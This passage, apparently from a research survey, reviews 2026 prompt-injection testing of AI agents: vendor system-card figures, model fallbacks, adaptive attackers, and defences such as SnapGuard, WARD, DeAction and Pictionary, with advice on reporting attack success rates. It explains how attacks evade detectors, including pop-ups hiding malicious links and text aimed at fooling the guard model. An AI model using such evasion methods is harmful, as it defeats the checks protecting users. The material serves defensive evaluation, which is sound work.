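A more serious problem is that models do worse if they were targets in the competitions, because contestants tailor their attacks to the model they are attacking. For this reason, Anthropic warned in July that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result wasn't comparable with the others, and in September it stopped reporting results for models that recent competitions had targeted.

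This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that every remaining model faces attacks that people wrote for other models. The benchmark therefore measures how well good attacks carry over to a new model. A competition aimed at Opus 5 would very likely have produced a higher rate.

### Opus 5, measured twice

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1. Fable 5.1 is the version of a new model that Anthropic offers to everyone, and Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards for approved users. Anthropic included new results for Opus 5 for comparison. The table shows these beside the July results, both with thinking switched on.

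| Test of Opus 5 | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 1 attempt | 0.2 percent | 0.4 percent |
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0 percent | 4.8 percent |
| Coding, share of attempts | 0.56 percent | 2.68 percent |
| Coding, scenarios broken | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Coding with probes, share of attempts | 0.18 percent | 0.39 percent |
| Coding with probes, scenarios broken | 4 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
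| Computer use, share of attempts | 0.54 percent | 0.18 percent |
| Computer use, scenarios broken | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser, share of attempts | 3.70 percent | 2.09 percent |
| Browser, scenarios broken | 11 of 129 | 7 of 110 |
| Browser with auto mode, scenarios broken | 0 of 129 | 0 of 110 |

The attacker seemed to succeed against Opus 5 in about a third of the coding scenarios in July, but succeeded in about two-thirds in September. Attack success rates in computer use and the browser fell, so the September results weren't worse in every setting.

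Anthropic reported several changes between the two cards:

- The Gray Swan benchmark grew from 28 to 37 scenarios and from 1,130 to 1,804 attacks, with material from a second quarter of competitions.
- Anthropic left its blocking classifiers on. These look for misuse in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and when one of them blocks a request, an older model answers instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback. It now requires outside testers to keep these classifiers on, and the September results were the first to include fallbacks.
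- Gray Swan corrected a mistake in its settings. In earlier cards, runs of Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" had in fact used thinking, because a default in Anthropic's software had changed.
- The browser test had 110 scenarios instead of 129, and Anthropic ran it only with thinking on and at high effort.

The coding test kept its 40 scenarios and 200 attempts, and Anthropic described the attacker's training the same way in both cards. Sonnet 5's results with thinking hardly changed. The attack success rate in the coding test was 0.31 percent in July and 0.3 percent in September, and the attacker succeeded in seven scenarios both times. Anthropic reports that none of Sonnet 5's coding requests fell back to another model, compared with 57 percent of Opus 5's.

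The benchmark's scenarios, its attacks and the handling of blocked requests all changed together, so the 2.0 and 4.8 percent figures don't measure quite the same thing. Anthropic doesn't explain how much of the rise for Opus 5 came from each change. A separate rate for the coding requests that Opus 5 answered itself would have helped, but Anthropic doesn't give one.

According to the July card, attacks on Opus 5 in computer use succeeded 0.54 percent of the time with thinking and 0.39 percent without, so turning thinking off seemed to do no harm. In September the corrected figure without thinking was 3.57 percent, or about 100 successes in 2,800 attempts, compared with five when thinking was on. The attacker broke four of the 14 scenarios instead of one. For six weeks, a developer who turned thinking off to save money could have relied on a published figure for a different setting.

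Nothing suggests that Anthropic or Gray Swan meant to mislead anyone. Both results are public only because Anthropic retested an older model and published the correction, but most readers will have seen only the first figures.

### When an older model answers

Fable 5.1's results show how much difference a fallback can make. In the September coding test, 9.26 percent of attacks on the model succeeded, and they broke 31 of 40 scenarios. This is much worse than Opus 5's result and looks like a step backwards.

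But the cybersecurity classifier flagged so many requests to Fable 5.1 that 95 percent of them fell back to Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded in 9.77 percent of the requests that Opus 4.8 handled and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 handled. The result for Fable 5, the previous version, was similar, with Opus 4.8 answering 99 percent of requests. Anthropic attributes the gap between the Fable models and the others almost entirely to these fallbacks.

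Anthropic had added the classifier to stop people from misusing a powerful model for hacking. In this test, the classifier also sent most of the work to an older model that was easier to hijack. The company says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

The 369 requests don't prove that Fable 5.1 is immune. The classifier passed on only the requests it labelled harmless, which may have contained weaker attacks or none of the most effective ones. Because a user gets whichever model answers, testing the whole product, as Anthropic did in September, gives a better idea of the user's risk than testing the new model alone. Developers can use the separate rates to see what to fix.

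Most of the successful browser attacks on Fable 5.1 also came after a fallback to an older model. Without auto mode or probes, 29 attempts succeeded across 10 of the 110 scenarios, and an older model had taken over in 21 of those attempts. With auto mode, none succeeded. The only success against auto mode in the September test came in a Fable 5 session that had fallen back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked the successful browser attacks by hand and judged that all were in low-severity scenarios.

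On the Gray Swan benchmark, falling back to an older model made no visible difference. Attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs where an older model answered and four of the 5,471 where Fable 5.1 did. Overall, an attacker had a 1.0 percent chance of success within 15 attempts, the lowest rate Anthropic reported for any model.

Most of these successes were in computer use, where the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts was 4.1 percent, compared with 0.3 percent in coding and zero with other tools. The difference fits the results for Opus 4.6 in February, although it rests on only five successful runs. In the Shade tests, however, Fable 5.1 resisted attacks far better in computer use, where two of 2,800 attempts succeeded, than in coding. The most dangerous setting for this model therefore depends on the test.

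### A stronger version of the same attacker

The September card contains one more coding test, which used a new version of Shade that Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The attacker again had 200 attempts at each of the same 40 scenarios. For models with thinking on, the table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios broken.

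| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3 (7) | 19.47 (36) | 15.76 (35) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68 (27) | 90.93 (40) | 18.21 (40) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70 (31) | 86.87 (40) | 34.09 (39) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26 (31) | 56.87 (38) | 12.80 (36) |

In July, Anthropic had reported that 0.56 percent of coding attacks on Opus 5 succeeded. With a better-trained attacker, 91 percent succeeded. Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern when they retested twelve published defences, but here the developer published the higher figure itself.

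The models' ranking also changed. Opus 5 had the second-lowest rate against the earlier attacker and the highest against the new one. A customer who used the earlier test to choose between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 would have picked Opus 5, which did worse in the later test. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate both times, so the earlier test was some help in comparing models, but it was a poor guide to the size of the risk.

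Opus 4.8, acting as a fallback, answered about 64 percent of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and every successful attack was among those requests. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Some attacks did succeed against Opus 5 and Fable 5 without a fallback being involved.

The probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 by four-fifths, but the attacks still broke all 40 scenarios. The probes would be a real obstacle to an attacker who can try only once or twice, but one who can keep trying would eventually get through. They did much less for Sonnet 5, where the attack success rate fell only from 19.47 to 15.76 percent. Anthropic didn't report this test with auto mode's second layer, which might have stopped more of the attacks.

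Anthropic regards the new attacker as a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to do as well, since they can't practise on the exact scenarios. That is probably right for an ordinary criminal, but less certain for someone who buys the same product and practises on their own copy, as a winner of the LLMail-Inject contest said a real attacker would. Anthropic plans to make the stronger attacker its main coding test, so its next published rates may look much worse even if its models have improved.

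### Autumn 2026

OpenAI published new figures on October 7. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99 percent for robustness against direct injection and 97.13 percent against indirect injection.

The second number matters more for agents, which spend much of their time reading things that strangers wrote. It means a failure rate of 2.87 percent, nearly 300 times the rate for direct injection. This rate and the 3.1 percent for a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol on the Gray Swan benchmark come from different tests, so they don't show whether OpenAI's models improved between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. For the same reason, neither can be compared with Anthropic's rates.

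Google's models have been catching up on the Gray Swan benchmark. In September Anthropic reported that the best model from another company was Gemini 3.7 Flash, with a 9.2 percent chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts, compared with 24 to 53 percent for most of the others. Anthropic competes with these companies, but Gray Swan ran the test.

Gemini 4 has since replaced that generation, and at least one security company has found attacks that work on it. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, with attacks modelled on ones the company has seen in real use. The company says its attacks have succeeded against leading models from every provider, and that no other known benchmark has recorded a success against Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from finding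 them. If its claim about other benchmarks is right, their zero success rates reflected the attacks they used at least as much as the model's resistance.

Anthropic has also released a newer model, Fable 5.2, on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), ten weeks after the card for Fable 5.1. At that pace, a customer who waits for outsiders to retest a model will often get the results after its developer has replaced it.

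## 2026: defences that inspect images and screenshots

Outsiders who attack a commercial agent usually can't see how its detectors work, but academic researchers have published several defences for screen-reading agents in enough detail for others to rebuild them. SnapGuard and WARD inspect what the agent sees, DeAction checks what it is about to do, and In-Context Defense adds worked examples to the agent's prompt. Their designers reported good results, some close to perfect. In November 2026 another group attacked all four with pages adapted to each defence.

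### Looking for signs of an attack on the screen

A large vision model can check every screenshot for injections, but this is slow. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o took 14.5 seconds per image. The paper's own detector takes 1.8 seconds because it uses only simple image statistics and transcription software.

The image check measures how much the level of detail varies across a screenshot. At each pixel, the software calculates ∇x, which is how sharply the brightness changes between that pixel and its neighbours. It then takes the variance of the size of these changes over the whole screenshot x:

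φ(x) = E[‖∇x‖²] − (E[‖∇x‖])²

Here E means the average over all pixels. A page full of photographs, text and buttons has a high φ(x), and a plain page has a low one. Du and colleagues observed that screenshots containing an attack tend to be unusually smooth, so SnapGuard flags any screenshot whose φ(x) is below a threshold. They set the threshold so that this check would flag at most 5 percent of harmless images.

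The text check transcribes the screenshot twice, once as it is and once with the nearly white areas inverted, which makes faint writing on a white background easier to read. It then compares the text with a list of patterns, such as requests for clicks or passwords and attempts to override the user's task. This is quick, and anyone can see which pattern caused an alarm.

Du and colleagues tested SnapGuard on 2,185 malicious images from eight published attacks and 948 harmless ones. On average it caught 66 percent of the attacks, compared with 55 percent for GPT-4o, but its rate ranged from 13 to 82 percent depending on the attack. SnapGuard also flagged 14 percent of the harmless screenshots, while GPT-4o flagged none.

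The SnapGuard paper emphasises the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. SnapGuard scored 0.75 and GPT-4o 0.71. However, about 70 percent of the test images contained attacks, while almost everything a real agent sees is harmless. If one screenshot in 1,000 contained an attack, SnapGuard would raise roughly 200 false alarms for every attack it caught.

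Du and colleagues also added random noise to the screenshots, and SnapGuard still worked well. This result is relevant to blurry or compressed images, but, as with image classifiers, resistance to random noise is little evidence of resistance to attackers. Du and colleagues left testing against adaptive attackers to future work.

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained WARD, a small language model, specifically as a guard. It uses the user's request, the screenshot and text from the page's code to decide whether the page contains an injection. It also reports where the injection is and what the attacker seems to want. The two versions, with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters, are small enough to finish before the agent has chosen its next action.

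The training has three stages:

1. The guard learns from 177,585 labelled examples, about half of them harmless. Many of the harmless examples contain an ordinary notice, placed on the page in the same way as the attacks, so that the guard doesn't learn to treat every pop-up as malicious.
2. It learns to resist attacks on itself, in which text on the page tries to make the guard report that nothing is wrong. Before this stage, such text reduced the share of VPI-Bench attacks that the larger version caught to as little as 17 percent. Afterwards it caught all of them.
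3. It practises against Gemini 3 Flash, which gets up to five attempts to write an injection that the guard misses. Gemini also checks that each injection is still a realistic attack. The guard then trains on the ones it missed, earning a full reward for the right verdict and location and half for the right verdict alone. The researchers repeated this cycle three times.

WARD detected every attack that Cao and colleagues took from VPI-Bench, WASP and the 2024 pop-up study. When it guarded two agents on VPI-Bench, it cut their attack success rates from 34 and 77 percent to zero. On ordinary web tasks it wrongly flagged fewer than 0.4 percent of steps, far below SnapGuard's rate on screenshots, though the two groups used different pages.

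Unlike SnapGuard's designers, Cao and colleagues tested adaptive attacks. In one test, they took the attacker from the third stage of training, ran it on new websites and gave it ten attempts instead of five. It succeeded on 3 percent of the samples against the larger guard and 6 percent against the smaller one, down from 22 and 29 percent before that stage. But the guards had already been trained against this attacker, so the result is weak evidence of how they would perform against a different one.

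Their other test used an unfamiliar attacker, running on GPT-5.1, and 1,700 text tasks such as summarising and answering questions. The attacker succeeded about 3 percent of the time against WARD, compared with 46 percent against Data Sentinel. This result is more convincing, but the test had no images, and they gave no false alarm rate for texts like these. Nobody had yet tested WARD against a new attacker who could adapt what appeared on a page. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that WARD may miss attacks that use invisible pixel changes.

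### Checking actions and coaching the agent

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeAction, which intercepts each action a computer-use agent proposes and checks whether it serves the user's task.

DeAction first asks a language model whether the action is an obvious step, such as opening the email program when the user wants to send an email. If it is, the agent carries on. Otherwise the model writes a longer analysis. It looks for suspicious instructions on the screen, works out what the click or keystroke would do, predicts the consequences and judges whether they fit the task. If they don't, DeAction explains the problem to the agent and asks for a different action, up to a fixed number of retries. The model reads short summaries of earlier steps, which are quicker to process than a long series of screenshots.

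Ning and colleagues tested DeAction on 2,264 actions that people had labelled. Of these, 1,000 didn't serve the user's task. The agent was following an injected instruction in 562 of those cases, and the rest were its own mistakes. With GPT-5.1 Thinking as the checking model, DeAction caught 77 percent of the bad actions, and 90 percent of its alarms were correct. It raised false alarms on about 7 percent of the good actions. These cause limited disruption because the agent gets another chance and doesn't have to abandon the task.

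In live tests, DeAction cut the attack success rate by more than 90 percent without reducing the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. According to Zhang and colleagues, who later tested it, its designers didn't consider attacks tailored to the defence. DeAction's model looks at the same screen as the agent, so an attacker can try to mislead both.

*In-Context Defense in Computer Agents* (Yang, Ci and Shou, 2025) describes an older, simpler defence that puts a few worked examples in the agent's prompt, each with a screenshot, a task and a good response. If the screenshot contains an attack, the response first lists the parts of the screen to ignore and then chooses an action. If it doesn't, the response notes that nothing looks unusual and continues with the task. The defence worked best when the agent thought about risks before planning its next action.

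With GPT-4o as the agent's model, this cut the success rate of pop-up attacks from 58 to 5 percent, while a plain warning about pop-ups hardly helped. For attacks using misleading elements in a page's code, the examples cut the success rate from a little over 40 percent to between 4 and 17 percent, depending on the type. The agent completed more ordinary tasks than before on one benchmark and slightly fewer on another.

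These tests used fixed attacks from earlier papers, and the agent's worked examples covered the same kinds of attack. In 2024, Hines and colleagues distrusted their own good result with worked examples for this reason. Yang and colleagues describe the approach as easy to update because fewer than three examples were enough for each type of attack, but someone has to notice a new type before they can write an example of it.

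### AdaptiveVPI and its three levels

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt all four defences for AdaptiveVPI, a benchmark in which the attacker knows how each defence works. They also included three warnings from earlier studies and some simpler detectors, giving 10 defence setups for computer use and 11 for the browser.

Most attacks in VPI-Bench display the harmful request openly. AdaptiveVPI's pop-ups instead look like routine website notices, and only the link behind the button is malicious. The link's address is in the page's code but not in the screenshot, so a defence that inspects only the screenshot lacks the most important evidence.

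The benchmark uses ten websites, six pop-ups and three attacker goals. That gives 10 × 6 × 3 = 180 pages for each of the two kinds of agent, or 360 in all. Zhang and colleagues measure how far each attack gets:

- Diversion means that the agent reaches the attacker's page.
- Engagement means that it clicks, types or otherwise does something on that page.
- Compromise means that it completes the attacker's goal, by typing into a false sign-in form, granting a permission or requesting a file.

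Engagement and Compromise count only if they happen before the defence raises an alarm or blocks an action. The file attacks need one click and involve no attacker's page, so they count only towards Compromise. Ordinary code determines these results from page addresses, actions and server logs. The test for Compromise slightly favours the attacker, since typing anything into the form counts, even if it isn't a real password.

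Reporting separate levels of attack success helps to distinguish a good defence from an incompetent agent. With no defence, the browser agent reached the attacker's page in every run but did nothing there in 15 percent of them. If the researchers had reported only Compromise, a detector that never raised an alarm would have seemed to prevent those attacks. In computer use, by contrast, the undefended agent completed the attack every time it reached the page. With SnapGuard, it reached the page in 77 percent of runs but never interacted with it, so the improvement can be attributed to SnapGuard.

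The adaptive attacker knows what the defence examines and how it decides, but has no access to its parameters. A language model uses the defence's feedback to revise the page's wording and appearance, for at most ten rounds per page, counting the original version. The researchers then run the chosen version of each page three more times, which gives 540 runs for each combination of defence and kind of agent. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in Compromise. LLaVA here is an open vision model that the researchers prompted to look for injections.

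| Defence | Browser use, fixed pages | Browser use, adapted pages | Computer use, fixed pages | Computer use, adapted pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | not reported | 92.0 | not reported |
| LLaVA as detector | 89.3 | 95.9 | 92.0 | 95.9 |
| WARD, larger version | 87.0 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 96.1 |
| SnapGuard | 15.9 | 80.6 | 24.3 | 78.3 |
| DeAction | 70.4 | 74.1 | 60.9 | 88.3 |
| In-Context Defense | 90.9 | 95.2 | 36.9 | 69.8 |

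SnapGuard's results changed the most. It looked like by far the best defence against fixed pages, but within ten rounds the attacker had removed most of its advantage. Nearly all its alarms came from the image check, partly because the browser screenshots had plain borders that lowered their score, so its early success had little to do with recognising injections. SnapGuard raised no false alarms on harmless pages from the same ten websites, but that test doesn't show whether it would flag a plain, harmless page such as a simple sign-in form.

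In-Context Defense gave the browser agent no protection, even against fixed pages. In computer use it cut Compromise to 36.9 percent, but the rate rose to 69.8 percent once the attacker adapted. It worked better when the attacker wanted the agent to sign in, with a rate of 47 percent, because the worked examples showed the agent refusing to enter a password. The agent seems to have learned fairly specific lessons from these examples.

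DeAction stopped more adapted attacks in the browser than any other defence, but it also raised false alarms in 43 of 60 harmless browser runs, compared with only 5 of 60 in computer use. Zhang and colleagues tested DeAction under harder conditions than its designers did. They ran it on Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model than GPT-5.1, and ended each run at the first blocked action, so the agent had no chance to correct itself. A stronger checking model might be considerably better at both stopping attacks and avoiding false alarms.

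### What the 92 percent averages mean

Across all the defences, adapted attacks compromised the agent in an average of 92.0 percent of browser runs and 91.9 percent of computer-use runs. Adapting the attacks could add little to their success, because the original pages had already compromised undefended agents in 89 and 92 percent of runs, respectively, and most of the defences had barely helped against those pages.

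The fixed-page results for the same defences average about 81 percent in the browser and 78 percent in computer use, so adapting the attacks added 11 to 14 points. More than half of the increase in the browser came from SnapGuard, so the individual results are more informative than the averages.

The researchers didn't report adapted attacks on an undefended agent, which would have been the fairest comparison. LLaVA is a rough substitute, because it raised no alarms on the fixed pages and so amounted to no defence. Attacks succeeded against it about 90 percent of the time with the fixed pages and 96 percent with the adapted ones, presumably because the adapted pages were more persuasive to the agent itself. Measured against 96 percent, after the attacker adapted, SnapGuard still prevented about one attack in six, DeAction more than a fifth in the browser, and In-Context Defense about a quarter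 in computer use. That is poor protection, but better than the averages imply.

The agents also ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that is very easy to hijack. Anthropic has reported far lower attack success rates for its recent models in computer use, even without safeguards, so the 92 percent figure doesn't indicate the risk in a leading product. Zhang and colleagues also tested pages that had worked on Qwen against two other fairly small models, Gemma 4 12B and Muse Glimmer 30B, and these succeeded on average between 84 and 95 percent of the time. However, Gemma was usually about as easy to compromise without a defence as with one, so this result mostly shows that the same pages work against several models of this size.

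The attacker was weak too. Qwen3-VL-8B again revised the pages, and it had ten rounds, far fewer than the search attack had in the 2025 retest of twelve defences. Zhang and colleagues say their rates aren't upper limits. The increase against SnapGuard is probably the result that transfers best to agents built on other models, since SnapGuard examines the screenshot in the same way whatever model the agent uses.

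### A guard that learned to distrust pop-ups

WARD failed even before anyone adapted the attacks, so its failure needs a different explanation. On the fixed pages, its results were within about two points of those with no defence. Its designers' results held for the attacks they used. When Zhang and colleagues tested WARD on pop-ups from VPI-Bench, which contain openly malicious instructions, it again prevented every compromise.

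WARD had probably learned to recognise harmful requests, and AdaptiveVPI's pop-ups don't contain any. They resemble the ordinary notices that WARD's designers had included as harmless examples. WARD reads a page's code as well as the screenshot, but its software keeps only the text and the tag names, which would normally leave out the address a button links to. If so, WARD couldn't have detected where the button led.

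Zhang and colleagues then retrained the larger version of WARD on their attack pages. The compromise rate fell from 91.5 percent to zero in computer use and from 87.0 percent to zero in the browser. To check for false alarms, they made harmless versions of the same pop-ups, with legitimate notices and no malicious link. The original guard flagged 1.1 percent of these, while the retrained one flagged 38.9 percent in computer use and 76.7 percent in the browser. On harmless pop-ups from VPI-Bench, retraining raised the false alarm rate from zero to more than 40 percent.

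A browser agent that stops at three out of four harmless pop-ups would be close to useless on most commercial websites. The guard seems to have learned to treat all pop-ups of this kind as dangerous, which would be expected if its input doesn't include the link that makes some of them malicious. More examples might not fix this. Giving the guard the link's address, or having ordinary software check the address before the agent clicks, would at least supply the missing evidence.

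The zero also shows only that WARD can learn to block these pages, and an attacker who adapted to the retrained version might get past it too. Zhang and colleagues compare the zero with the rates for fixed pages, 91.5 and 87.0 percent, and describe no new round of adaptive attacks on the retrained guard. They also don't mention keeping some pages out of its training to use in the test.

### Turning untrusted text into a picture

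Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind AdaptiveVPI, use images as a defence in *Render Before Reading*. Their system, Pictionary, converts all untrusted text into a plain picture of black writing on a white background before the model reads it. The developer's and user's instructions remain as text.

The idea is that models learn to follow instructions mostly from text, and learn to treat images mainly as things to describe. A model might therefore read an instruction in an image correctly without any tendency to follow it. To test this, the researchers gave six models pairs of contradictory instructions, such as to answer in French or in German, with one typed and the other in an image. When given only one instruction, each model nearly always followed it. When the two conflicted, the models followed the typed instruction between 2 and 300 times as often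 as the one in the image, depending on the model.

Pictionary resembles the encoding version of spotlighting, but its designers tested it much more thoroughly. The team, which includes Florian Tramèr, who had worked on the 2020 and 2025 retests, attacked it with reinforcement learning, an automated attacker that rewrote whole injections, and seven human experts who spent 144 hours attacking it at a cost of about $20,000. The automated attackers optimised some injections directly against the pictures, and the human experts could see the agent's replies and actions.

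The researchers then ran every successful injection against all six models and, as Athalye and colleagues had recommended, counted a test case as broken if any injection worked. The table shows the percentage of cases broken in AgentDojo's banking tasks.

| Model | Untrusted content as text | Untrusted content as a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3 | 31.0 |
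| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0 | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 |

Pictionary protected Claude Haiku 4.5 very well but did almost nothing for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The improvements for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are so small that each probably reflects a single test case. A developer therefore can't assume that the defence will work on a new model until they have tested it by attacking that model. Still, few defences of this kind have kept so much of their effect on any model after a serious attempt to break them.

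Fixed attacks alone would have made Pictionary look stronger. On AgentDojo, they succeeded 0.8 percent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with Pictionary and 7.7 percent against GPT-5.4 mini. Those tests covered more of the benchmark than the banking tasks, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, but the fixed attacks succeeded less often, as they usually do.

How much the defence reduces task completion depends on the task. For agents handling customer-service requests, the completion rate fell by about one or two percentage points. On a software-repair benchmark, Kimi-K2.6's rate did not fall, but GPT-5.4 mini's fell by 10 points and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 9. An agent that edits code has to copy existing lines exactly, and one misread character can spoil the edit. Images also cost more to process than text, though the total cost at most doubled in the researchers' measurements.

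The protection could also disappear as models change. The researchers trained three open models on harmless instructions written in images, with no attacks in the training data, and the success rate of injections in images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. A developer might do similar training to make a model better at working from screenshots, without thinking about security. Anyone using Pictionary would need to retest it after each model update.

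Pictionary can't protect a computer-use agent from attacks in screenshots, because those attacks are already pictures. Its designers acknowledge this and did not test image attacks. Pictionary could help protect an email assistant from attacks in plain text, but not from those in a scanned letter or a photograph.

Models' reluctance to follow instructions in images isn't enough to protect them either. In September 2026, *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested seven simple defences against images optimised to hijack undefended commercial models. None of the defences brought the attack success rate close to zero on all three models tested. The researchers didn't adapt the images to the defences, so the tests can show that a defence fails, but not that it would withstand an attacker who adapts to it. One warning lowered the success rate on GPT-5.5 only from 47 to 46 percent.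 Shrinking and re-enlarging each image lowered it to 4 percent, but the rate may rise again once an attacker takes the resizing into account.

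## How to test a defence and report the result

Attack success rates against the same defence can differ greatly between tests, as they did for SnapGuard once the attacker could revise the web pages. Anyone who publishes a result therefore needs to describe the test that produced it.

### What a reader needs to know

A credible claim covers at least these points:

- What the attacker knew about the defence, and whether they could see the agent's replies.
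- How many attempts the attacker had, and whether the rate is a share of attempts or of scenarios.
- Which settings the testers covered. A rate for coding is a poor guide to browsing. For a multimodal model, readers also need to know whether the attacks arrived as page text, readable writing in an image, faint writing or pixel changes.
- Which safeguards were on, and who gets them. Anthropic's rate of 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 in the browser applies to its own products, according to VentureBeat, and developers who build on the model directly don't get the same safeguards.
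- How the testers decided that an attack had succeeded.
- How often the defence blocked something harmless.
- How much useful work the agent lost.
- When the testers prepared the attacks, which model they prepared them against, and which version of the product they attacked.

*Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual*, from the newsletter tairc, recommends recording the version of the complete system before testing starts, because the model's name doesn't identify the other parts of the system.

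A claim that met these requirements would be more useful to a customer than "99 percent secure". It might read as follows, with invented figures. "In November 2026, testers who knew how our detector worked had 100 attempts at each of 60 browser tasks that they hadn't practised on. All the attacks were visible writing in screenshots, and the testers revised the attacks as they went. Ordinary code checked whether they reached their goal. They did so in 31 tasks with the detector off and 9 with it on. The detector wrongly stopped 12 of 600 harmless tasks."

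### What counts as a success

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark from the ICML machine-learning conference, show how much depends on the scoring rule. Their 21 scenarios include drafting replies to support tickets and reviewing expense claims. One language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds, reading each reply before it tries again, while the defending model starts afresh every time. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, with five battles for every combination:

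21 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 945

The attacker won 108 battles under the main scoring rule, which mostly checks particular parts of the model's output, and 152 under a broader rule that counted forbidden content anywhere in the output. In one scenario, about confidential assessments of suppliers, the attacker won none of the 45 battles under the main rule and 24 under the broader one.

Neither rule is clearly right. The broader one counts cases where a model repeats a forbidden phrase while refusing to help, even when the attacker supplied the phrase. The main rule can miss real leaks. It also counts some cases where the model approved insecure code that the attacker may already have fixed. Excluding those cases reduces the total to 97.

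The published rates differ between versions too. Jain and colleagues' abstract on the conference website gives attack success rates of 8.3 to 19.0 percent for the three defending models, while the full paper gives 7.9 to 16.8 percent. The gap is small, but someone comparing a new model with the wrong version could mistake the difference for progress.

The average over all the scenarios also hides large differences between them. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall rates. But when Jain and colleagues ran more battles in a scenario about a previous user's password, Opus leaked it in 30 of 60 and GPT-5.4 in 6. Gemini accepted a research paper because of a forged instruction in 26 of 60 battles, and Opus never did. A warning in the prompt about contradictory additions cut the average attack success rate in six scenarios from 41 to 26 percent, but it had no effect on the password leaks, so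 a company whose agent handles passwords could not rely on that average.

### Calculating from one attempt to 200

It is tempting to measure the success rate p of a single attempt and calculate the rest with 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, which assumes that attempts are independent. Against Opus 4.6 in computer use without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. For 200 attempts, the formula gives

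1 − (1 − 0.178)<sup>200</sup> ≈ 1

Anthropic measured a success rate of 78.6 percent after 200 attempts, VentureBeat reported. If the attempts were independent, the chance of all 200 failing would be far below one in a trillion.

The most likely explanation is that the scenarios differed in difficulty. The 17.8 percent is an average, and some scenarios may give way to almost any attack while others resist all 200. If scenario i has its own probability p<sub>i</sub>, the share of n scenarios that the attacker breaks is on average

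S(k) = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> [1 − (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>k</sup>]

A scenario with p<sub>i</sub> close to zero adds almost nothing to this sum, no matter how large k is. Three such scenarios out of 14 would explain the measured rate.

The same thing happened when Yin and colleagues attacked Data Sentinel, the detector that checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key. A single attempt succeeded 52 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one success in ten tries would be expected more than 99.9 percent of the time, but the measured figure was 63 percent.

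The formula can also make a defence look too strong, because it doesn't account for what an attacker learns from failure. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, success rates for the three models were 0 to 1 percent in the first round and were still rising when the attacker ran out of rounds. To find out why, Jain and colleagues compared attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies with attackers that couldn't. With 15 attempts each, the attackers that could see them won 13 of 36 battles, while the others won none.

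Testers should measure success over many attempts and publish the rate at several attempt counts. Using several attackers also helps. Three attacking models together found about twice as many different successful inputs as the best one alone, though they also had three times as many battles.

### What zero successes can show

When Anthropic tested Opus 5 with auto mode on, no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. Suppose that attacks of this kind would really break a share p of similar scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)<sup>129</sup>. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the usual 95 percent upper bound:

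p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/129</sup> ≈ 0.023

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 2.3 percent. If it were 1 percent, more than a quarter of tests this size would still find nothing.

The attacker had ten attempts in each scenario, but these are not 1,290 independent tests, because attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Treating them as independent would wrongly lower the bound to about 0.2 percent.

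The bound also applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. By the same calculation, the 72 Claude Code scenarios without a successful attack give an upper bound of about 4 percent. That bound didn't cover Johann Rehberger's attack on the product, which usually worked, because his attack wasn't drawn at random from the firm's collection.

Adding more attacks won't fix this if they are all alike. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which two automated attackers produced 7,132 and 4,282 working attacks on a small model. The researchers retrained the model on each collection separately, then tried three unfamiliar attacks. The best of these hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the one trained on the smaller collection in 11. The test was small, but training on the larger collection gave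 worse results in three of the four setups.

The researchers think the attackers kept rewording a few tricks. A developer who advertises thousands of test attacks should therefore also say how many different techniques those attacks use.

Testing on several benchmarks helps for the same reason. *PIArena* (2026) reports that defences which work on one benchmark often fail on others. Even a defence that does well on all of them may not be secure. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), simple filters achieved perfect security on every public benchmark tried, but a stronger attack got past every existing defence, including the filters.

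### False alarms and lost work

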